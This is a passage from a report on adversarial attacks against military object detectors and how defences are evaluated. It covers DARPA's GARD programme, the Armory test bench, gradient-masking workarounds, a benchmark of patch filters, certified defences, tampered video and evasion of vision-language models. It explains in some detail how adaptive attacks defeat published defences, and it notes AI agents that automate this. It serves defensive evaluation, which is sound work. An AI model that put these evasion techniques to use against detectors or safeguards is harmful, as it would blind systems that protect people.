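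RAND now recommends that governments prepare fallback options, share information about incidents with allies, and review every significant incident to establish its cause. For a vision system, such a review would need the original images from each sensor. If the army has kept only the detector's bounding boxes, investigators can't rerun the frame at another scale or check what the radar recorded.

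## DARPA's GARD programme: testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

RAND recommended running a detector at several image sizes, but never tested the idea against an attacker who knew about it. DARPA made that kind of test part of Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a research programme it announced in February 2019. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) set out three aims: a theory of what makes models vulnerable, defences against broad classes of attack instead of single attacks, and a test bench for comparing defences.

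DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), set out four years of work, starting with single sensors and ending with combinations such as a camera and a depth sensor. A team that built defences could not also build the test bench, so that no team would evaluate its own defences.

The call also set numerical targets. Let *N* be a model's score on clean inputs without a defence, *P* its score under attack without a defence, and *M* its score under attack with one. The main measure is the share of the lost performance that the defence recovers:

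(*M* − *P*) / (*N* − *P*)

A useless defence scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. For still images, DARPA wanted more than 0.3 in the first phase, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third. A second measure compared the new defence's recovery with that of an existing defence, and the final target was a ratio above 3. That target was odd, because a new defence could meet it only if the existing one recovered less than about a third of the loss. For audio and video the final target was 100, which even a perfect defence would miss if the existing one recovered 2% of the loss.

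### What the programme left behind

DARPA's *GARD* page lists four public resources but no final scores against these targets. Teams from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research produced the resources.

Armory, the programme's test bench, takes most of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. IBM started this software library in 2018 and gave it to the Linux Foundation in 2020, according to VentureBeat. The Toolbox also covers poisoning and model theft.

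APRICOT is a set of more than 1,000 photographs of real scenes containing printed adversarial patches. Each patch aims to make a detector report one of ten kinds of everyday object. Because the photographs are real, they include the effects of printing, distance and light that defeated RAND's patches. But the researchers computed the patches before any new defence existed, so APRICOT can't show what an attacker would do after studying that defence. A follow-up set, described in Armory's *Scenarios*, deals with this by photographing green panels instead, at three distances, three heights and three camera angles. An evaluator can then compute a new patch for each defence and insert it digitally. (Researchers released a larger patch dataset in 2025.)

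Google contributed a self-study course containing defences with known faults for people to practise on. Bruce Draper, who then ran GARD, told DARPA (2021) that the aim was to help researchers understand how their ideas really work and avoid common mistakes.

### An Armory evaluation, step by step

The evaluator starts with a configuration file that specifies the dataset, model, attack, metrics and any defence. Armory loads these into a container, a packaged software environment that lets other people repeat the test on their own computers. It first scores the model on clean images to get a baseline, then runs the attack and scores the model on the altered images. Finally, it repeats the test with the defence switched on. Some defences clean the image before the model sees it, and others correct the model's output.

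The evaluator also has to decide what the attacker knows about the defence. If they compute a patch against the undefended model and then switch on the defence, they are testing an attacker who doesn't know about it. To test an adaptive attack, they have to compute the patch with the defence already in place.

One of Armory's scenarios uses CARLA, a driving simulator. Its images show city streets with a green panel somewhere in view. Armory replaces the panel with a patch and adjusts the patch to the scene's lighting, so that it looks printed. In one version the detector receives both colour and depth, and the attacker can alter both. Armory's developers published these results for a set of 20 test images:

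| | Clean | Robust DPatch attack | Adversarial Patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP, no defence | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| mAP, with defence | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Real objects missed, no defence | 3% | 13% | 21% |
| Real objects missed, with defence | 4% | 6% | 14% |
| False objects per image, no defence | 1.0 | 4.8 | 22.6 |
| False objects per image, with defence | 1.5 | 2.1 | 13.7 |

The defence recovers 0.08 of the 0.09 that the first attack took away, or about 0.9 on GARD's measure, which would easily meet the second-phase target. It recovers only 0.07 of the 0.40 lost to the second attack, or about 0.18, and misses even the first-phase target.

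The second attack was probably more effective because, unlike the first, it can calculate how each pixel of the patch affects the finished image, including the lighting adjustment. Computing time does not explain the difference, since the first attack ran for 2,000 steps and the second for only 1,000. An evaluator who had only the first attack would have had no reason to doubt the defence.

With only twenty images, the gap between 0.50 and 0.57 could be partly due to chance. The fall from 0.89 to 0.57 is harder to explain by chance.

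The developers also tested a detector that used colour alone, with JPEG compression as the defence. Compression removes fine detail and may remove some of the attack with it. In this test it removed a few false objects, but the detector missed more real ones. Its overall score (mAP) fell from 0.79 to 0.74 on clean images and from 0.72 to 0.64 under the first attack. The second attack lowered the undefended detector's score to 0.38, but the developers left the defended score blank because their compression code gave the attack no usable gradient. Without one, the attack could have failed even if the compression offered no real protection.

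### Hidden gradients

A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each pixel, that gives how fast the model's loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Most strong white-box attacks follow it. At each step the attacker brightens the pixels with positive numbers, darkens those with negative numbers, and trims the result to stay within the permitted change:

*x*ₙₑₓₜ = trim(*x* + α · sign(gradient))

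Here α is the step size. If the gradient is missing or wrong, the attack has no useful direction to follow and fails, even when a small change to the image would still fool the model.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can cause this. It may contain an operation such as rounding, which has no useful gradient. It may act at random, so the gradient differs each time. Or it may pass the image through so many repeated calculations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. Designers sometimes do this deliberately, but often don't realise they have done it.

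Suppose a defence rounds every pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth. Pixels at 0.54 and 0.541 both become 0.5, so a tiny change has no effect on the model and the gradient is zero. An evaluator can get around this by running the real defence on the image but ignoring the rounding when calculating the gradient. If the gradient at the rounded image shows that brightening this pixel would raise the loss, the evaluator brightens the original pixel. After a few steps it reaches 0.56, the defence rounds it to 0.6, and the model receives a different image.

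In symbols, if *g* is the defence and *f* the model, the evaluator uses

gradient of *f*(*g*(*x*)) ≈ gradient of *f*, measured at *g*(*x*)

This works when the defence returns an image close to the one it received, as most image-cleaning defences must for the model to recognise anything. Otherwise, the evaluator looks for a smooth function that behaves much like the defence and uses that function's gradient instead. The substitute gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack usually needs more steps.

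Athalye and colleagues used the method to attack five published image transformations, including JPEG compression. The designers had reported accuracy above 60% for the strongest transformation, but the new attack reduced that to 0%. JPEG compression is therefore a very weak baseline for testing a new defence, although Armory uses it as the baseline in many scenarios.

For defences that use randomness, the evaluator averages the gradient over many random draws. One such defence resized each image by a random amount and added a random border. Averaging over a sample of the possibilities reduced its accuracy to zero, although its designers had thought an attack covering all of them was computationally impossible.

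### Three reviews of published defences

*Obfuscated Gradients* was the second of three reviews that changed how researchers judge defences. The first, Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), is the study of ten detection methods that NIST cites. In the second, published in 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. They found that seven relied on hidden gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two both used adversarial training, and the team could not make either perform worse than reported.

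By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues picked thirteen of these defences and still circumvented every one. Most of the designers acknowledged that the attacks worked.

These four examples come from the 2018 and 2020 reviews. In each, the attacker could change every pixel by up to about 8 steps out of 255.

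| Defence | Accuracy its designers reported under attack | Accuracy under an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and borders | 32.8% | 0% |
| Repainting the image to resemble the training data | 46% | 9% |
| Coding each pixel as a row of ones and zeros, plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Keeping only the strongest signals in each layer, plus adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |

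The last two results are worse than those of adversarial training alone, which kept accuracy at roughly 50% under a comparable attack. Adding the new defence therefore made the model easier to fool. The designers had trained their models against attacks that the new defence had already severely weakened, so the models never learned to resist a strong one.

One of the thirteen defences shows how the designers' own adaptive tests could miss a weakness. It adds random noise to each image and measures how the model's scores change. Ordinary attacks produce images that the model classifies with unusually high confidence or that are very close to being classified differently, and the defence can detect both from how the scores respond to noise. The designers tested an attack that allowed for the noise, and reported that the defence detected 71% of attacks. But their attack still pushed the model's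 confidence as high as it could, which made the attacked images detectable. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary image of another class and altered the attacked image until the model gave it the same scores. This attack fooled the classifier every time and, after they adjusted it further for noise, the defence detected none of the images.

All this evidence concerns classifiers and faint changes to whole images. A patch on a truck is a different problem, and a defence that looks for patches might work where these defences failed. But the mistakes were mostly in the testing, and someone evaluating a patch defence could easily make them too.

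### Rules for evaluating a defence

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues turned this experience into a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The first item is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly, because a worthless defence could pass every item.

The evaluator should begin by stating what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers make the same assumption about codes, keeping only the key secret. A defender may also keep something secret, such as fresh random numbers for each image, provided it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. A test of a military detector should therefore give the attacker full details of the defence, even if the real design is classified.

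The evaluator designs the adaptive attack after the designers have finished the defence, and has to design it again if they change the defence. Carlini and colleagues think tests against attackers who don't know about the defence are of very limited use.

An evaluator can check in several ways whether the attack itself is broken. An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step, and allowing larger changes should make it more successful. With no limit on the changes, it should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the whole image. A white-box attack should do better than a black-box attack or random noise. If any of these results doesn't hold, the gradient is probably hidden or the attack badly tuned, and the model's score under attack is weak evidence that the defence works. The evaluator should also double the number of steps and check that the result stays about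 the same.

Evaluators should report performance on clean images alongside performance under attack. If a defence rejects suspicious images, they should show how many clean images it rejects at each setting. They should also combine the results of different attacks image by image, counting an attack as successful on an image if any of them works. Suppose one attack hides the trucks in images 1 to 4 of a set of ten, and another hides those in images 5 to 8. Each succeeds 40% of the time, but an opponent who can choose between them for each image succeeds 80% of the time, so evaluators should report 80%.

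GARD followed these rules only in part. The call for proposals limited the programme to published attacks and barred the teams from developing new ones, though the builders of the test bench could adapt existing attacks to each scenario. This limit may have mattered less than it seems, because Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences with techniques already in the literature. The hard part was fitting those techniques to each defence.

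They also concluded that nobody could automate this fitting, which is now less certain. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language models the description and code of a defence and asked them to break it. The test included 24 practice defences from Google's course and 51 implementations from real research projects. In the first version, the best success rate on the real defences was 21%. The later conference version reports 37%, and 87% on the practice defences, using a combination of AI agents from 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then. An evaluator should probably run such an agent early, because an opponent can do the same. However, an agent's failure is weak evidence that a defence is sound.

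### From DARPA to the Pentagon's AI office

In March 2024 Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, said the agency had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which could adapt them to military needs. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported that the Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, as the programme was ending.

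The original Armory is no longer developed. Two Six Technologies replaced it with a simpler library, partly under an Army contract for the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), CDAO's collection of test software. The Toolbox continues as an open project, and in March 2026 Cankurt's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* listed a July 2025 release as the latest. IBM also worked with JATIC on HEART, a version for military testers that contains a selection of the Toolbox's attacks and works with the other JATIC tools. A presentation at *DATAWorks* listed drones and surveillance among HEART's intended uses.

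JATIC covers more than adversarial attacks. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) describes tools that look for wrong labels in a dataset, split data fairly into training and test sets, and write reports. JATIC also offers a ready-made platform for organisations without their own. CDAO's *Analytic Tools*, now on a Department of War website, still lists JATIC. The description says the tools test robustness and resilience but gives no results for any military model, so outsiders can't judge how much they have improved the models in service.

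CDAO used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defence, but now sits under the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Some analysts feared that this would sideline its work, while Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it lets the office move faster. Staff may be a bigger problem than software. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. That figure is for oversight posts and isn't a count of the people who test models. But if each defence needs its own attack, a downloaded library of old attacks isn't enough without people who know how to change them.

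### Simulated streets and civilian objects

DARPA classed GARD as basic research and excluded military systems and military datasets from it. The CARLA scenarios contain ordinary street objects, and APRICOT's patches imitate everyday things. Armory includes some material closer to military work, such as satellite images with 62 classes of object, and pairs of radar and optical images in which the attacker alters only one image. Even so, a good score on Armory would not show that a defence protects a detector looking for camouflaged vehicles in infrared from several kilometres away.

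Pasting patches in digitally spares the attacker the problems of printing and distance, so a defence that fails in CARLA might still cope with a real patch seen from the air. But the attacker can only use the green panel, while a real opponent could choose a larger patch, cover the whole vehicle or add decoys. Defenders also should not rely on distortions from printing and photographing a patch to spoil an attack. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) found in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* that attackers can allow for those distortions with the same substitute gradient that breaks image-cleaning defences.

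Armory is most useful for rejecting weak defences cheaply. If a defence fails on 20 simulated streets against an attacker who knows how it works, its designers can work on it before anyone pays for a test flight. A defence that passes still needs testing on the army's own sensors and targets, and then as part of a complete system in the field. DARPA left that field testing to its later SABER programme.

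## A benchmark of eleven patch defences: checking images while the system runs

An evaluator can use Armory to test one defence in depth, but an army protecting a detector has to choose among many. Published results are hard to compare because each team picks its own attacks, settings and patch positions. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) puts eleven patch defences through the same tests.

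The researchers computed 94 patches, using 13 attack methods and 11 object detectors. They pasted each patch into 1,000 photographs, producing 94,000 images. Most of the patches hide people, while a few make a detector report people who aren't there. The photographs come from public collections of everyday scenes, so the ranking may not hold for trucks seen from a drone. But many of the weaknesses the benchmark exposed have little to do with people.

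Nine of the eleven defences are filters. A filter covers any area that resembles a patch before passing the image to the detector, so an army can add one without retraining the detector. The other two are certified defences, which offer a mathematical guarantee against patches of limited size and number.

### How filters find a patch

The most direct method is to train another model to recognise patches. Segment and Complete (SAC) marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, fills out its shape and removes it. NAPGuard draws a box around each patch and is trained to catch natural-looking ones, such as a pattern that resembles a dog. Adversarial YOLO (Adyolo) adds "patch" to the objects that a standard detector can recognise. All three may miss a patch that looks different from their training examples.

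Some filters search for unusual texture instead. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) finds areas where brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Jedi uses entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels in a small window are:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of pixels with a given brightness, and the sum runs over all brightness levels. Entropy is 0 bits for a window of 64 identical pixels and 6 bits for a window of 64 pixels that all differ in brightness. Patches tend to score high because they contain a lot of detail in a small area, but gravel and foliage can score high too. Zmask looks for parts of the image that produce unusually strong signals inside the detector's network.

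Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, designed a filter that needs no examples of patches. Its first clue is that a patch has little to do with its surroundings. The software slides a window across the image and calculates the mutual information between each window *A* and its neighbours *B*:

*I*(*A*; *B*) = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *B*)

The last term is the uncertainty about *A* that remains once *B* is known. One piece of road helps predict the next piece much better than it helps predict a patch lying on the road. PAD also checks for differences in image quality. A patch usually comes from a different source than the photograph, so it changes by a different amount than the rest of the image when the software recompresses the image at several quality settings. This clue should be weaker for printed patches, since the whole scene goes through the same lens and compression. PAD then finds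 the patch's exact outline with Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that divides images into regions, and fills the patch with black.

The last group of filters relies on generative models, which learn to produce images. NutNet uses a network trained to compress and rebuild small blocks of ordinary photographs. The network rebuilds unfamiliar blocks badly, so NutNet covers any block where the copy differs too much from the original. DIFFender uses a diffusion model, the technology behind many image generators, to locate the patch and repaint the area.

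*DisPatch* (2025), a newer defence that regenerates images with a diffusion model, even improved detection in some cases. *DisPatch* attributes the improvement to training the diffusion model and the detectors on the same photo collection. A military detector learns from very different images, so pulling its input toward everyday photographs could make detection worse.

### Results with pasted patches

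Zheng and colleagues give AP on a scale from 0 to 100, so the 0.89 in the ten-truck example would be 89. In the table, "average" is the mean over all hiding attacks and detectors, and "worst" is the lowest score for any combination of attack and detector. The clean scores come from the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*.

| Filter | AP on clean images | Average AP under attack | Worst AP under attack | Seconds per image |
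|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 30.7 | – | – |
| NutNet | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.07 |
| PAD | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 | about 30 |
| NAPGuard | 92.7 | 75.9 | 46.9 | 0.46 |
| LGS | 86.6 | 71.6 | 29.6 | 0.83 |
| Adyolo | 92.7 | 63.1 | 26.6 | 0.06 |
| SAC | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 | 0.04 |
| Jedi | 87.9 | 58.9 | 19.0 | 3.4 |
| Zmask | 91.0 | 56.7 | 6.4 | 0.42 |
| DIFFender | 86.6 | 56.2 | 12.0 | 12 |

The three best filters raise average AP from about 31 to about 76. On GARD's measure, NutNet recovers 74% of the lost performance, which would meet the programme's second-phase target but not its final one. However, the attackers in this test knew everything about the detector but nothing about the filter, so NutNet might do worse against an adaptive attack.

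Results also vary widely between detectors, which the averages don't show. YOLOv7, one of the more robust detectors, had an AP of 65.1 under attack without any filter. NutNet, the best filter overall, lowered this to 63.7, while NAPGuard raised it to 77.7. NutNet also lowered YOLOv7's AP on clean images from 95.6 to 87.2. An army should therefore test a filter with the detector it will use.

NutNet loses accuracy on clean images because it sometimes mistakes background for a patch. SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard almost never make this mistake on clean images, so they lose very little accuracy there.

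Some of the filters are too slow for live video. At 30 frames a second, a filter has 33 milliseconds for each frame, and even SAC needs 44 on the benchmark's computers. NutNet can process about 14 frames a second, enough to check every third frame. PAD takes 30 seconds an image, which would suit an analyst studying a satellite photograph but not a drone in flight.

The team also tested one attack that makes detectors report a person who isn't there. PAD and NutNet removed every false detection with all six detectors tested. Adyolo made little difference, and it made the result worse with some detectors, because it often recognised the patch itself as a person. These defences don't help against an inflatable tank, because it has no patch to remove.

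### Natural-looking patches and new training data

Most filters barely improved detection when the patch looked natural. Two attacks in the benchmark produce patches that resemble a dog. Without a filter, AP was 73.5 under one and 71.2 under the other, and SAC changed these scores by less than 0.2. However, these natural-looking patches were weaker than the three other attacks in the comparison, which lowered AP to between 34 and 44.

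Zheng and colleagues found that natural-looking patches differed from other patches in their overall statistics, so training a filter on one kind did little to help it handle the other. Earlier researchers had thought that natural-looking patches evade defences because they contain less fine detail, but Zheng and colleagues measured the detail and found little difference.

More varied training data helped, which fits that explanation. The researchers retrained SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard on 60% of their images, which raised AP under attack by 15 points on average. On a cloak pattern left out of the training data, SAC's score rose from 4 to 71, but Adyolo's rose only from 18 to 22. When they retrained NAPGuard on GARD's APRICOT photographs instead, its score on the cloak fell from 52 to 44.

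*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) also reports that published defences are still weak against unfamiliar patches, and attributes this to the shortage of patch datasets. An army that buys a trained filter will probably have to supply patches computed against its own detectors and placed on its own vehicles.

### The best patch finder isn't the best protector

Developers often judge a filter by how accurately it finds patches. A common measure is intersection over union, which divides the number of pixels in both the filter's mask and the real patch by the number in either.

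Suppose a truck carries a patch of 2,500 pixels. A filter that covers 2,000 of them and nothing else scores 2,000 / 2,500, or 0.80. Another filter that covers the whole patch and 7,500 pixels of empty road scores 2,500 / 10,000, or 0.25. The first filter scores higher, but the uncovered fifth of the patch may still hide the truck. The extra area covered by the second filter is only road, which isn't needed to find the truck. If those 7,500 pixels had been part of the truck, the score would still be 0.25, but the filter itself might have hidden the truck.

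In the benchmark, NAPGuard was by far the most accurate at finding patches. NutNet was only average at this, yet attacks succeeded least often against it. These are the results for five of the attacks:

| Attack | AP without a filter | NAPGuard: overlap with patch | NAPGuard: AP | NutNet: overlap with patch | NutNet: AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.6 | 77% | 79.2 | 18% | 68.0 |
| AdvPatch | 33.9 | 65% | 74.4 | 21% | 72.3 |
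| TC-EGA | 44.4 | 49% | 68.2 | 44% | 80.2 |
| DM-NAP (natural-looking) | 71.2 | 35% | 74.0 | 13% | 81.3 |
| GNAP (natural-looking) | 73.5 | 11% | 81.3 | 39% | 80.5 |

Against AdvPatch, NAPGuard's masks were three times as accurate as NutNet's, but AP was only two points higher. Against DM-NAP, NAPGuard's masks were again much more accurate, but it protected less well than NutNet.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that evaluators should instead measure AP for the attacked object. That is the right acceptance measure for an army buying a filter to restore detection. The contract should name the detector and set minimum scores for clean images, the average attack and the worst attack. A requirement to find 95% of patches could lead the army to buy the wrong filter.

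However, AP does not measure how well a filter warns people. To use a filter for warnings, the army needs to know how many attacks it misses and how many false alarms it raises per hour, and the benchmark reports neither. Pixel overlap is also a poor measure here, because a warning can be useful even if the mask is badly placed.

### Printed patches and printed clothes

Zheng and colleagues tested printed patches by taking 540 pictures with a phone. They used 30 patches, five light levels, distances of three, six and nine metres, and angles from one side to the other. The attacks weakened with distance, and the filters did worst when the patch roughly faced the camera.

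LGS and NAPGuard worked well on the printed patches. PAD performed worse than many of the other filters because it often misidentified people as patches and blacked them out. RAND's drone mostly flew at 400 feet, more than ten times the longest distance in this trial, so the results provide little evidence of how well the filters would work on images taken from the air.

Larger patterns are harder to defend against. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) first tested a defence that limits the strength of signals inside the detector. It worked against an ordinary patch, but gave no benefit against a patch one and a half times as wide that was computed with knowledge of the defence.

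The team then printed a pattern on cloth and had it made into a shirt and trousers. Two people wore the clothes and turned around in front of a camera. The researchers had computed the pattern against three detectors: one undefended, one with the signal limit and one with adversarial training. They then tested it on nine defended detectors, seven of which had not been used to design it.

| Defence | Share of frames in which the clothes hid the wearer |
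|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Adversarial training | 65% |
| LGS | 83% |
| Jedi | 88% |
| SAC | 96% |
| NAPGuard | 96% |

SAC and NAPGuard gave no protection. These filters search for a patch on an object, and here the pattern covered most of the object. Even if a filter had recognised the pattern, covering it would have covered the person too.

SAC also made the detector worse at finding people in harmless patterned clothes. In simulation, the undefended detector had an AP of 89 on people wearing a random pattern, and adding SAC lowered this to 48. SAC had no effect on the benchmark's clean images, which show people in ordinary clothes. A test for military use should therefore include camouflage nets and unusual paint not designed to deceive a detector.

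The Russian stripes cover much of the truck, so they resemble these clothes more than a sticker. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) reports that earlier physical defences had been tested only on patches. Zheng and colleagues plan to test patterns on clothes and cars next. Until someone tests such patterns on vehicles seen from above, a good score against patches is weak evidence that a filter will work on a painted truck.

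### Attackers who know the filter

The benchmark also includes adaptive attacks. Zheng and colleagues repeated those that the filters' designers had published and built their own for the other filters. These attacks easily bypassed SAC. LGS was also vulnerable, because an attacker can require the patch to be smooth. Jedi and Zmask were more resistant. A patch with low entropy or weak internal signals can evade them, but it is also worse at fooling the detector.

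PAD was the least affected of all, but it may owe that result to a hidden gradient. The part of PAD that divides the image into regions gave no usable gradient, so the researchers computed patches that blended in with their surroundings instead of attacking the whole filter with a substitute gradient. Zheng and colleagues also say DIFFender's randomness made it harder to attack than NutNet, but an attacker can often overcome randomness by averaging over many runs. Neither PAD nor DIFFender has been shown to withstand a determined attacker.

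Feng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, use randomness in a different way. Their system detects the patch but leaves it in place. A patch usually lowers the detector's confidence in a person without removing every trace, so the system looks for places where the detector finds weak signs of a person. It then inserts a small picture nearby, for example of a zebra. The researchers design this picture so that the detector recognises it in an untouched image but misses it near a patch. If the detector misses it, the system raises an alarm.

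The system chooses the animal and its position at random. In tests on 688 images, attackers who knew every detail, including all the animal pictures, could not completely bypass it. A check takes about 0.1 seconds. But if the detector finds nothing even faintly suspicious, the system treats the image as harmless, which is an obvious weakness for an attacker to target.

### Certified defences

Every score so far depends on the attacks someone thought to try. A certificate is a proof that, for one particular image, no patch up to a stated size, whatever its design, can cause a specified failure.

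*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) provides such a proof without finding the patch. The software draws a line across the image and makes two copies, each with one side blacked out. It repeats this for many horizontal and vertical lines, runs the detector on every copy and combines the boxes. Wherever the patch is, some copies don't contain it, so it can't influence the detector's output on them. The software certifies a truck if, for every possible position of the patch, the detector still finds the truck in at least one copy without the patch.

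Suppose the truck is 200 pixels long and 100 high, and a patch of 50 by 50 pixels sits in the middle. The best horizontal cut removes the patch and leaves 25 rows of the truck, or 25% of it. The best vertical cut leaves 75 columns, or 37.5%, so the detector has to recognise the truck from that part alone. If the pattern covers the whole truck, no copy without the pattern shows any of the truck, and a certificate is impossible.

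According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), ObjectSeeker improved on the certified robustness of earlier methods by 10 to 40 percentage points and reduced performance on clean images by about 1%. In the benchmark it did worse than the best filters. Against one attack on the detector YOLOv3, AP was 32 without a defence, 69 with ObjectSeeker and 87 with NutNet. With two patches, ObjectSeeker stayed at 69 and NutNet fell to 84. Zheng and colleagues note that the computation ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the number of patches.

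But the attack in this comparison was not designed with the defences in mind. NutNet's score of 87 could fall far against a better attacker, while ObjectSeeker's certificates would still hold within their limits. A buyer should ask what share of trucks receives a certificate and for what patch size, because an AP of 69 does not mean that 69% of trucks are certified.

Some certified methods guarantee only that they will detect an attack. *DetectorGuard* (2021) raises an alarm but leaves the patch in place. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of guarantee to images that earlier methods could not cover, including those that the model misclassifies even without a patch.

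### 108 false alarms an hour

A hypothetical filter checks video at 30 frames a second and raises an alarm whenever it detects a patch. It wrongly flags 0.1% of untouched frames and catches 90% of manipulated ones. In this example, one frame in 100,000 is manipulated.

An hour of video has 108,000 frames. About one of them is manipulated, and the filter will probably catch it. It will also raise about 108 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

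(0.9 × 0.00001) / (0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.009

or less than 1%. To make half of the alarms real, the developers would have to reduce the false alarm rate to about one in 110,000 untouched frames. The benchmark's 1,000 source photographs are far too few to measure such a rate. Even a filter that raised no false alarms on 1,000 images might raise hundreds in an hour of video.

The obvious remedy is to alert the operator only after several flagged frames in a row. Manipulated frames usually come in runs, since a patch on a truck may stay in view for ten seconds, or 300 frames. If one frame in 100,000 is manipulated on average, an attack of that length will occur about once in 278 hours of video. The table shows the results when the filter waits for three flagged frames in a row.

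| Rule | False alarms per hour | False alarms per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Alert on every flagged frame | 108 | 30,000 |
| Three in a row, if false alarms are independent | 0.0001 | 0.03 |
| Three in a row, if each false alarm lasts 30 frames | 3.6 | 1,000 |

The middle row looks like a complete solution. If false alarms are independent, the chance of three in a row is one in a billion, so there would be about one false alert a year. The filter would almost certainly detect a patch that stayed in view for ten seconds.

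But false alarms usually have a cause, such as a camouflage net or a patch of gravel, that stays in view from one frame to the next. In the bottom row, the same 108 flagged frames come from 3.6 objects an hour, each of which triggers the filter for a full second. The operator gets far fewer interruptions, but only about one alert in 1,000 is real. Misses can persist too. If the filter catches 90% of patches and misses the other 10% in every frame, checking more frames won't catch the ones it misses.

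Software can also compare the detector's output for each frame with its output for an earlier one. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) describes a system for cars that does this and saves computing time by running a second, more demanding check only if the detected objects have changed sharply. However, a truck also disappears from the output when it drives behind a building, so a disappearance doesn't always mean an attack. The comparison also misses a truck that carries a patch from the first frame, because the detector never reports that truck in the first place.

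The slow filters could be useful in the same two-step arrangement. At 30 seconds an image, PAD would need 54 minutes to examine the 108 flagged frames from each hour, so one computer could just keep up. PAD's errors would have to differ from the first filter's, though, or it would confirm the same false alarms. Another sensor might be a better second check, since a camouflage net that sets off the camera's filter won't necessarily look unusual on radar.

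### Video with the pedestrians removed

An attacker who gets into the video feed doesn't need a patch. In *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026) digitally replaced pedestrians with plausible background in video from a road junction in South Carolina, which reduced a detector's pedestrian detections by up to 98%. A patch filter would probably find nothing, because the altered area looks like ordinary road.

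The researchers ran three publicly available detectors of photo editing, DeCLIP, MVSS-Net++ and PSCC-Net, on the original and altered versions of 191 frames. The detectors were 50% to 55% accurate, when guessing would give 50%. They gave an altered frame a higher suspicion score than an untouched one between 38% and 56% of the time, depending on the tool and settings, so a different alarm threshold would not have made them reliable.

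One figure in the results looks better than it is. DeCLIP and PSCC-Net had an F1 score of about 0.67. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If half the frames are altered and a tool flags every frame, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The two tools did little more than that, since they labelled most frames as altered.

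The result applies only to daytime video from fixed cameras, and to tools not trained on this kind of edit. A tool trained on such edits might do better, and a moving drone camera would make the removal harder. But even a perfect tamper detector couldn't restore the pedestrians removed from the video.

Hasan and colleagues suggest protecting each frame cryptographically and comparing it with data from other sensors. If the camera signs every frame with a secret key, the receiving computer can reject any frame altered after signing. Because the computer doesn't have to judge whether the picture looks suspicious, it raises almost no false alarms, as long as the system doesn't recompress or resize the video between signing and checking. A signature doesn't protect against a patch on the truck itself or an attacker who controls the camera.

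### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words, are also open to evasion. In NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, a small change to a picture of a red traffic light made a model answer "go" instead of "stop". A similar change could make it answer "eject", which the system's designers might never have anticipated. The attacker had full access to the model, and NVIDIA found that simple stickers were unlikely to work because they were too sensitive to placement and light. Filters that remove patches should in principle work for these models too, because they clean the image before any model receives it, but they were not built for faint changes to a whole picture like the one in NVIDIA's test. Many of these models also share the same image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers, so *Safety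 in Embodied AI* warns that a weakness in one encoder can spread to every system that uses it. A repair could spread in the same way. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that retraining the encoder on attacked images made robot-control models more resistant to patches. Newer defences designed for such models include *CertVLA* (2026), which offers certificates, and *Detect and Suppress* (2026), which acts on the model's internal signals. The acceptance measure also has to change, since a written answer has no boxes from which to calculate AP. A tester would have to decide which wrong answers matter, such as a description of the 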